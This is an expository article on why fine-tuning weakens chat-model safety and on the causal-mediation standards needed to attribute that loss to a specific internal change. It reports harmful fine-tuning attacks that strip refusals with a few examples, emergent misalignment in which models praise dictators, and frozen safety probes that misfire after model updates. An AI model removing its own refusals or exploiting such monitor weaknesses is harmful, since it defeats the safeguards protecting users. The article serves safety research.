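# Standards of evidence for mechanistic explanations of why fine-tuning breaks safety

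## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety, and what might explain it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. AI companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous ones. Their customers often fine-tune the assistant again for their own work. This second round can make the model answer requests it used to refuse, sometimes even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have documented this loss since 2023, and many now attribute it to some particular change inside the network. It is fairly easy to show that such a change exists, but much harder to show that fine-tuning alters the model's behaviour through that change, rather than the two merely occurring together.

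The chat model before the second round of training is the *aligned model*, and the same model afterwards is the *fine-tuned model*.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) gives the standard form of supervised fine-tuning. The data are pairs of a prompt x and a response y, and training adjusts the weights θ to minimise −Σ log p_θ(y | x), which makes the given responses more likely. The formula contains no term for safety. Training on refusals of harmful requests teaches the model to refuse, but if a later dataset holds thousands of helpful answers and no refusals, minimising the same formula pushes the model towards answering.

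Developers usually add preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

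Both full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can weaken refusal. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a d × d weight matrix W, the correction is a product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

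### Activations, and four things to do with them

A transformer, the network design behind current chat models, is a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

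Here h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its output, and h_ℓ is the stream after the full layer. The attention block, Attn, moves information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron, MLP, transforms each position separately. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open chat model, has 48 layers and a stream 5,120 numbers wide.

The values in the stream are *activations*. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the prompt, layer and token position. The position matters. At the last token of a user's request, the stream can already reflect what the whole request asks for. The model computes the first token of its reply slightly later, at the last position before the reply begins.

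Researchers often find that a property, such as the tendency to refuse, varies along a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only internal representation of refusal, or a complete one.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) fitted one to the last layer of GPT-2 medium, a small older model, and it distinguished toxic internet comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. Researchers studying fine-tuning usually use a *frozen probe*, which they fit on the aligned model and apply unchanged to the fine-tuned one.

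*Steering* changes a model's activations from h to h + αv while the model runs, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction. When Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction, the toxicity score of GPT-2's continuations on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245, with only a small loss of fluency.

*Projection* removes the part of an activation h that lies along a direction v, however large that part is. If v has length one, the result is h − (h·v)v. Researchers can apply projection to a finished model or at every step of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) did the latter with a small set of directions at once.

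*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures how the output changes. In the common form, described in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), both runs use the same model, but their inputs differ in a controlled way. *Cross-model patching* runs the same prompt through two models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Safety Routing Breaks* to copy activations between an aligned model and its fine-tuned version.

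### Three cases of lost safety

The behavioural evidence starts with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade. It is a strict version of *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. The table gives the rate before and after fine-tuning. The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

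| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The attack with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. The "obedient" examples contained no toxic content, and Qi and colleagues found that none of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. Fine-tuning on ordinary data did less damage, though a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally increased it. Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. With 100 safety examples alongside the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness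 rate was still 23.0%.

Later work supports these results. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) takes it as established that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removes refusal in both open and closed models. The effect is common with benign data but not universal. Guo and colleagues saw attack success rise from near zero to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of 138 fine-tuned models.

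*Emergent misalignment* is a different kind of failure, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As Nadaf recounts, the fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of the misbehaviour disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. On 8 selected questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how broad the effect is because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers picked the 8 questions after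 the fact for their interesting answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds they tried. Other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, also produce it, and the data need not be malicious. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports 5.9% misaligned answers after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, training on the code with the educational framing produced slightly more misaligned answers than training on the plain insecure code. The phenomenon is therefore real, but the evidence that it depends on bad intent in the data is weaker than the first result suggested, which matters for any mechanism meant to explain that dependence.

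The two kinds of failure also need separate explanations, at least to begin with. A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when people ask for it, while a model with emergent misalignment gives hostile or dangerous answers even when people haven't asked for them.

### Bypassed, not deleted

Before anyone could say how fine-tuning undoes safety training, someone had to say what safety training does. Two studies from 2024 gave similar answers.

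Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which combinations of task and object were either safe (designing a bicycle) or unsafe (designing a bomb). They ran matching analyses on Llama models where they could. Each of the three safety training methods changed the MLP weights only slightly. The change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, pushing them towards the weights' null space, which contains the inputs that a matrix maps to zero. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, produced activations close to those of safe requests, so the change had little effect on them.

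Lee and colleagues studied how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2. Each MLP block in the model outputs a sum of fixed vectors, each weighted by how well the residual stream matches a partner vector, and some of these fixed vectors promote toxic words. DPO training cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic vectors. Instead, tiny shifts spread over many layers moved the residual stream away from the region that activates those vectors. The abilities from pre-training were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and Lee and colleagues restored the toxic behaviour by reactivating the vectors.

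Jain and colleagues sought to explain jailbreaks, and Lee and colleagues studied toxic language in a model that didn't refuse requests to begin with. Neither study fine-tuned a safe chat model on new data and traced how its refusals failed. Both still give a reason to expect safety training to be fragile. If it makes only a small change that redirects the model's behavior and leaves its underlying abilities intact, a small further change could undo it.

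### Five explanations

Most proposals about fine-tuning fall under one of these:

- The model's activations no longer separate harmful from harmless requests. Qi and colleagues raised this kind of forgetting as a possible cause, without testing it.
- The activations still separate the two, but the signal that leads from harm to refusal has weakened. This can happen if, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports, harmfulness and refusal lie along distinct directions.
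- The refusal signal still forms, and the last layers override it with a stronger signal to comply, as Guo and colleagues argue.
- Training moves the model towards a different character, such as the "toxic persona" that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes, and broad misbehaviour comes with the character.
- The update moves the weights along a few directions to which safety is unusually sensitive, the view of Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*.

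The first three explanations are competing accounts of what happens to a single harmful request as it passes through the network. The idea of a changed character came instead from work on emergent misalignment, and it is less clear how it would apply to a model that complies more often after training on Alpaca.

The weight-based account describes how training produces the damage, so it could be true alongside any of the others. In Springer and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training objective bends its path into them. Displacement along those directions then grows at least with the square of training time t, and the loss of safety grows with the square of the displacement. Early in training, the loss of safety therefore grows at least as fast as t⁴, slowly at first and then abruptly.

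Measuring a change inside the model seldom settles which explanation is right. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of code models rotated their harmfulness-related representations by 54.4° on average. This could mean that the distinction between harmful and harmless has decayed, or equally that it survives along a new direction. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through training on ten harmful examples and found that activity along the model's refusal directions shrank while attack success rose. One change may have caused the other, or the same training update may have caused both.

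### Why it matters which one is right

Suppose a fine-tuned model complies with 40% of harmful requests. Its activations may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may still do so without the model acting on the distinction. Cao and colleagues point out that refusal rates don't show which has happened, and that the two problems need different repairs. The first requires restoring the distinction, while the second requires restoring whatever turns it into a refusal.

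The remaining explanations suggest other repairs. If late layers override an intact signal, a small change may be enough. Guo and colleagues report that starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase can cut attack success by 50% without retraining. If the cause is a persona, the repair is to suppress the feature that represents it, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did by steering in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. If the cause lies in fragile weight directions, the repair is to keep the update out of them. Safe LoRA, an existing defence, restricts the update to a subspace computed from aligned and unaligned versions of the model. Springer and colleagues would expect such a fixed restriction to fail, because the training path curves and the sensitive directions shift.

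The explanation also matters for monitoring. A harmfulness probe can flag harmful inputs to a model that has stopped refusing them, but only if the model's activations still distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. Even then, the probe's threshold may need resetting. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested one such probe before and after the update that turned the base version of Mistral-7B into its instruction-following version. The probe still ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones almost as well as before, but its false alarm rate at the old threshold rose from 1% to 15%.

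## What does it mean for an internal change to mediate lost safety?

According to all five explanations, fine-tuning weakens safety by causing a particular change inside the network. Statisticians call such an intermediate cause a *mediator*. Their usual example is a drug that acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so part of the drug's effect on them comes from the aspirin. In the case of lost safety, fine-tuning is the *treatment* (like the drug), the internal change is the mediator (like the aspirin), and harmful compliance is the *outcome*.

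An internal change mediates lost safety only if fine-tuning causes the change and the change affects the model's answers. This rules out a probe score that drops after fine-tuning but has no influence on the answers, as well as a layer that the model needs in order to refuse but whose activations fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

### From regression to potential outcomes

For decades researchers studied mediation with linear regression, and the best-known recipe is the one that Baron and Kenny published in 1986. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, sets out the model behind it:

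m = αt + u_M

y = βt + γm + u_Y

Here t is the treatment, m the mediator and y the outcome, while u_M and u_Y stand for everything else that affects m and y, respectively. Raising t by one unit raises y by β directly and by αγ through the mediator, for a total of β + αγ. Baron and Kenny's method first regresses the outcome on the treatment alone, which gives the total effect. It then adds the mediator to the regression, which should reduce the treatment's coefficient to β. The drop in that coefficient is the mediated effect, αγ.

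The recipe fails if u_M and u_Y are related. In Pearl's running example, the treatment is an educational programme, the mediator is homework and the outcome is an exam score. If time spent on homework varies with intelligence, the regression attributes some of the effect of intelligence to homework. Assigning the programme at random doesn't help, because homework still isn't assigned at random. Judd and Kenny recognised this problem in 1981, but Baron and Kenny's article left it out, and by Pearl's account most researchers in psychology and the social sciences then ignored it.

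The recipe also assumes that an hour of homework adds the same number of points with or without the programme. If the programme makes homework more useful, there is no single γ, and it is unclear what the drop in the coefficient measures.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person spends time both with and without the exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl, this result discouraged work on the subject for nine years. Interest returned when Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, posted online in 2013), defined the effects without assuming linearity and gave conditions under which they can be identified from data. Researchers now most often cite the condition of sequential ignorability, which rules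 out unmeasured causes that the treatment or the mediator shares with the outcome. The newer methods generalise the older one and, according to VanderWeele (2016) in *Explanation in causal inference*, largely reduce to it when treatment and mediator do not interact.

### Four runs of two models

The modern definitions use *potential outcomes*, the results that the same unit, here a prompt, would show under different conditions. Let a = 0 stand for the aligned model and a = 1 for the fine-tuned model, and let M(a) be the value that the mediator takes when model a runs on the prompt. Then Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when model a runs with its mediator set to the value from model a′. This is an ordinary run if a = a′ and a hybrid otherwise.

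Hybrids made mediation hard to study in people. A doctor can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment only by treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Running a prompt through a network doesn't change the network, so researchers can run the same prompt through both models as often as they like and use cross-model patching to produce the hybrids directly.

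The following figures are invented. They give the average harmful compliance over a set of harmful prompts in each of the four runs.

| | Mediator from the aligned model | Mediator from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model runs | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model runs | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All the effects are differences between these cells.

| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1,M(1)) − Y(0,M(0)) | 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 |
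| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(1,M(0)) − Y(0,M(0)) | 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(0,M(1)) − Y(0,M(0)) | 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(1,M(1)) − Y(1,M(0)) | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Interaction (INT) | Y(1,M(1)) − Y(0,M(1)) − Y(1,M(0)) + Y(0,M(0)) | 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.12 |

The pure indirect effect is the harm that appears when the aligned model receives only the mediator's new value. The total indirect effect is the harm that disappears when the mediator's old value is restored in the fine-tuned model. The pure direct effect is the harm that fine-tuning does while the mediator stays at its old value. The word "direct" is slightly misleading, because this effect covers everything else that fine-tuning changed, including other activations and the weights of later layers that read the mediator. A large direct effect may simply mean that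 fine-tuning causes the harm through another mediator that nobody measured.

Adding up the formulas gives two identities:

TE = PDE + PIE + INT

TIE = PIE + INT

So the two indirect effects differ by the interaction. In the example, the mediator alone adds 18 points of harmful compliance and the rest of the fine-tuning alone adds 28, for a sum of 46. Together they add 58. The extra 12 points are the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present.

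The share of the damage attributed to the mediator depends on which model receives the intervention. Inserting the fine-tuned value into the aligned model gives 0.18/0.58, or 31%. Restoring the aligned value in the fine-tuned model gives 0.30/0.58, or 52%. Both calculations are correct, so one paper could report "31% mediated" and another "52% mediated" for the same two models and the same mediator.

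The shares also depend on the scale of the outcome. Many interpretability studies measure outcomes in logits or log-odds rather than probabilities. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the four rates become −3.89, −1.39, −0.85 and 0.41. The total effect is then 4.30, the pure indirect effect 2.51 and the total indirect effect 1.25. The share is 58% for inserting the change and 29% for undoing it. Although the models are the same, inserting the change now gives the larger share, and the interaction has turned from positive to negative. A share mediated therefore means little unless the study states both the direction of the swap and the scale of the outcome.

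The average interaction can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose that no swap ever makes a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. Some prompts need both changes before the model complies, and each of these adds to the interaction. For others, either change alone is enough, and each of these subtracts from it. An average of 0.12 could mean that 12% of prompts need both changes and there are none for which either is enough, or that 30% need both and either is enough for 18%. An average of zero could likewise hide a good deal of interaction in both directions. Because every prompt can go through all four runs, a study can count these cases.

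The *controlled direct effect* needs different runs. It compares the two models with the mediator at one fixed value m for every prompt:

CDE(m) = Y(1,m) − Y(0,m)

If we project a direction out of both models and compare their harmful compliance, we measure the controlled direct effect CDE(0), where the mediator is the activation's component along that direction. The controlled direct effect can depend heavily on m, the value at which the mediator is held. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The pure direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at its untreated level of zero, where the drug does nothing. But if the doctor gives the patient aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug works, and the controlled direct effect is not zero.

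The controlled direct effect, which is measured by holding the mediator fixed, has no indirect counterpart. Isolating the indirect effect would require blocking every path except the one through the mediator, and holding the mediator fixed blocks only that one.

### One name for two quantities

The literature often calls an indirect effect "natural", but the term has two definitions. Robins and Greenland conceived the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl formalised it as "natural", as Pearl (2011) recounts in *The Mediation Formula*. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the treatment at its baseline, Y(0,M(1)) − Y(0,M(0)), which is the pure indirect effect and equals 0.18 in the example. VanderWeele and some others define the natural indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which is the total indirect effect and equals 0.30.

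Pearl objects that the second definition describes a different transition from the total and direct effects. It measures how the outcome changes when the mediator returns to its old value. With this definition, the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect (TE = PDE + TIE), whatever the interaction. With Pearl's own definitions, they do so only if one of the effects is taken in reverse. The total effect then equals the direct effect of going from 0 to 1 minus the indirect effect of going from 1 to 0, which here is 0.28 − (−0.30) = 0.58.

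The disagreement has carried over into research on language models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows VanderWeele, so in its notation NIE = PIE + INT. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a 2020 study of GPT-2, follows Pearl. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses the terms "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effects, which are clumsier but unambiguous. Because usage varies, readers can be sure what a study measured only by checking its formula.

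Whether an indirect effect is "pure" or "total" depends on which model is the baseline. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call the run that supplies the patched activation "clean" and the run that receives it "corrupted". They scale the result so that 0 means no recovery of the clean behaviour and 1 means full recovery. If a researcher treats the aligned model as clean and the fine-tuned model as corrupted, the score in the invented example is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 0.52. This is a pure indirect effect of restoring safety if the fine-tuned model is the baseline, and a total indirect effect of losing safety if the aligned model is the baseline. Here the aligned model is always the baseline.

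### Mediation inside a language model

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought these ideas to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which investigates which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned about 3.1% probability to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. The treatment changed "nurse" to "man", which raised the probability of "he" to 31.5% and lowered that of "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93.

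To measure the indirect effect, they kept the prompt about the nurse and set a chosen neuron to the value it would have had if the prompt had said "man". Any shift towards "he" then had to come through that neuron. They did the same with attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. Here they used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he".

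Changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all the neurons. But when neurons were changed one at a time, their indirect effects added up to only 4.0, less than 4% of the 112.3 effect of changing them all together.

For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues noted that in a nonlinear model this also requires that there be no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the small interaction to the small treatment, a single changed pronoun, and report larger interactions on other tasks. Fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, so the near-additivity in GPT-2 gives little reason to expect the effects of fine-tuning to be additive.

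Studying fine-tuning also changes what the swap can accomplish, because it involves two models. Vig and colleagues compared two prompts in one model, so replacing all the neurons reproduced an ordinary run on the other prompt, and the indirect effect equalled the total effect by definition. This no longer holds with two models. If a researcher copies the aligned model's entire residual stream at a middle layer into the fine-tuned model, the later layers still process it with fine-tuned weights. Any harm that remains is evidence about where the damage lies, since no activation up to that layer can account for it.

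### How correlation misleads

As a second invented example, suppose a residual stream contains just two numbers, h₁ and h₂. A probe reads h₁, but the later layers use only h₂ to determine whether the model refuses. Fine-tuning happens to lower both numbers at the same rate.

| Training steps | h₁ (the probe's readout) | h₂ | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.20 |
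| 200 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The probe's harm readout does not mediate the rise in harmful compliance. The correlation between the two is almost exactly −1, so a plot of them would look like strong evidence that it does. But setting h₁ to 1 in the aligned model leaves compliance at 0.02, since h₂ is still 4, and setting h₁ back to 4 in the fine-tuned model leaves compliance at 0.60. Both indirect effects are zero, and the whole effect of 0.58 bypasses the readout.

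In this table, h₁ falls by one with every 100 steps, so adding it to a regression that already includes the number of steps adds no information, and no statistical method can separate their effects. Even in data where the two are less closely tied, adjusting for the mediator is different from setting it. Pearl stresses in *The Mediation Formula* that holding a mediator fixed means intervening to set its value, and that comparing cases that merely happen to share a value can create associations that no causal path produces.

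Comparing many fine-tuned models has a similar weakness. A higher learning rate might shift the probe's readout further and also, through a separate mechanism, weaken refusal more. The models with the largest shift in readout would then be the least safe, even if the shift had no effect on safety. Vig and colleagues point out that probes measure a correlation between activations and a property, so the information may be present by coincidence without the model using it.

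A swap can also mislead if it includes more than the claimed mediator. Copying both h₁ and h₂ from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one raises compliance to 0.60. This shows that the pair mediates the effect, but not that the faded readout does. The experiment has to swap exactly the mediator given in the explanation.

A missing correlation doesn't rule out mediation either. Pearl recalls the classic example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancies, which promote it. If the two effects balanced, women on the pill would have no more thrombosis than other women, even though both causal paths were active. Likewise, a fine-tuned model with an unchanged refusal rate might have a weaker refusal signal and some other change that compensates for it.

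### Necessary, sufficient and mediating

Papers on model internals often call a component "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour. Pearl connects both words to mediation. The total indirect effect, which is the total effect minus the pure direct effect, measures necessity. It is the part of the effect "owed to" mediation, because it would not occur if the mediator did not respond to the treatment. The pure indirect effect measures sufficiency. It is the part "explained by" mediation, because the mediator's response alone is enough to produce it. In the four-number example, the mediator's change is necessary for 52% of the damage and sufficient for 31%.

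The two figures agree when there is no interaction, but with strong interaction they can be as far apart as possible, as two extreme cases show. A 1 means the model complies with a given harmful prompt, and a 0 means it refuses.

| Case | Y(0,M(0)) | Y(0,M(1)) | Y(1,M(0)) | Y(1,M(1)) | PIE | TIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either change enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

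*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical version of the first case, due to Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. If a mediator worked this way, a researcher who only inserted the fine-tuned mediator into the aligned model would call it irrelevant, while one who only restored the aligned mediator in the fine-tuned model would say it carries the entire effect. In the second case, where either change is enough, their conclusions would be swapped.

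In everyday use, "necessary" and "sufficient" are even further from mediation, because they describe what happens when someone removes or adds a component, regardless of what fine-tuning did to it. VanderWeele discusses genetic variants that raise the risk of lung cancer, and notes that eliminating smoking would also eliminate almost all of the variants' effect. That doesn't show that the variants act by making people smoke more, since they could instead make each cigarette more dangerous without changing how much people smoke. Smoking would then be necessary for the effect without mediating any of it.

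The same can happen with refusal. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model's representation of harm unchanged but stops the later layers from using it. Then M(1) equals M(0), so every indirect effect is zero. Erasing the representation from the original and fine-tuned models would still remove the difference between them, because both would comply, so that result doesn't show that fine-tuning acted through the representation.

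Tests of sufficiency have a similar problem. Pushing activations far enough along some direction may make an aligned model answer harmful requests, which shows that the direction can control refusal. Because an experimenter can choose any value for the mediator, while mediation concerns the values it actually takes in the two models, M(0) and M(1), this result is evidence about fine-tuning only if fine-tuning moves the activations along that direction by a comparable amount.

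The relevant quantity depends on the purpose. A developer who hopes to repair a fine-tuned model by restoring one activation needs the total indirect effect, since the rest of the fine-tuning will still be in place. Someone who wants to know whether the change in that activation could break an otherwise intact model needs the pure indirect effect. A developer who plans to hold an activation at the same value in every deployed model needs the controlled direct effect at that value, which measures the safety gap that would remain between the original and fine-tuned models.

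## Which assumptions does a mediation claim need, and does a neural network meet them?

Researchers who build the two hybrid runs can measure their outcomes, but those who have only records of ordinary runs must infer them. This inference requires *identification assumptions*, which are conditions under which the data determine a causal quantity. A study of language models may need all of these assumptions or almost none, depending on how it handles the mediator.

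### What ordinary data must satisfy

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proves that three conditions are enough to identify these effects. Let A be the treatment and X the characteristics measured before treatment.

*Consistency* links what researchers observe to the potential outcomes. If a unit has A = a and M = m, then its mediator is M(a) and its outcome is Y(a,m). The outcome may depend on the mediator's value but not on how it arose, so a value that an experimenter imposes must have the same effect as the same value occurring naturally.

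*Positivity* requires every relevant combination to have some chance of occurring:

0 < Pr(A = a | X = x) and 0 < p(M(a) = m | A = a, X = x)

*Sequential ignorability* has one part for the treatment and one for the mediator. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and both lines must hold for all values of a, a′, m and x:

{Y(a′,m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X = x

Y(a′,m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X = x

The treatment part means that, among units with the same X, which units receive the treatment is unrelated to how they would respond to it. The mediator part means that, among units with the same X and the same treatment, the mediator's value is as good as random.

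Under these conditions, the average outcome of a hybrid follows from ordinary data. Leaving out X for brevity,

E[Y(a,M(a′))] = Σ_m E[Y | A = a, M = m] · p(M = m | A = a′)

For the fine-tuned model with the aligned model's mediator, this means weighting the fine-tuned model's outcome at each mediator value by how often the mediator takes that value in the aligned model.

Randomising the treatment satisfies only the part of the assumption that concerns the treatment, not the part that concerns the mediator. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto give the example of an experiment in which 136 students watched a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The hypothesis was that the public-order version would make students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about public order. The researchers could randomise the story but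 not the attitude. Conservative students might both care more about order and have more sympathy for the Klan, in which case the data would mix the effect of the attitude with the effect of ideology.

Without the mediator part of the assumption, a randomised experiment cannot establish whether the average indirect effect is positive or negative when the mediator and outcome each take two values. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) showed this in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* by calculating the range of average indirect effects compatible with such an experiment, which always includes zero.

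### Independence between worlds

The mediator part covers the case in which a′ differs from a. It therefore implies something about two situations that cannot both happen to the same person:

Y(a,m) ⊥ M(a′)

This is *cross-world independence*. Here, the outcome a prompt would have in the fine-tuned model at a given mediator value must be independent of the prompt's mediator value in the aligned model. Pearl needed the same condition in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that "no physical experiment can ensure it", and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions.

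The condition can fail even when nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome within either treatment group. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, imagine a study of whether knee surgery improves quality of life by making people walk faster. A hypothetical gene damages natural knees, so it slows people who have not had surgery, but it cannot affect an artificial joint. It also worsens surgical scars, which lowers quality of life after surgery. The gene causes no confounding within either group. But people with the gene would walk more slowly without surgery and scar worse with it, so walking speed without surgery, M(0), is related to quality of life with surgery at a given walking speed, Y(1,m). Something similar could happen with prompts if a certain style of wording lowered the harm readout only in the aligned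 model and raised compliance only in the fine-tuned one.

Andrews and Didelez simulated this kind of failure. With a yes-or-no outcome and plausible settings, the worst error was small in absolute terms, about 0.04, but the true direct effect in that case was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Without the cross-world assumption, the same data were compatible with any direct effect from −0.424 to 0.566.

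A more common source of failure is a *treatment-induced confounder*, a variable L that the treatment changes and that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome. Andrews and Didelez write the system as

L = f_L(A, ε_L)

M = f_M(A, L, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(A, L, M, ε_Y)

where the ε terms are independent and stand for everything else. The mediator without treatment, M(0), depends on L(0), while the outcome with treatment, Y(1,m), depends on L(1). Both L(0) and L(1) contain the same ε_L, so they are usually related. Measuring L doesn't solve the problem, because the data contain L(0) or L(1) for each person and never both. An exception is a fully linear system, in which the treatment shifts L by the same amount for everyone, so either value gives the other.

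Such confounders are everywhere in a transformer. Fine-tuning changes the early layers, which affect both the activations in a middle layer and, by other routes, the answer. For data on people, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes an alternative, *interventional effects*, in which each unit gets a mediator value drawn at random from the other treatment group instead of its own. With language models, this would mean patching in an activation from a randomly chosen prompt. Interventional effects avoid the cross-world assumption, but they measure something different, and Andrews and Didelez warn that the direct and indirect interventional effects may not add up to the total effect.

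### Comparing many checkpoints

Suppose researchers take a large collection of fine-tuned models, like the 138 that Cao and colleagues studied, and record each model's average harm readout and harmful compliance without changing any activations. They are then in the same position as the researchers in the news experiment, and the mediator part of sequential ignorability can easily fail.

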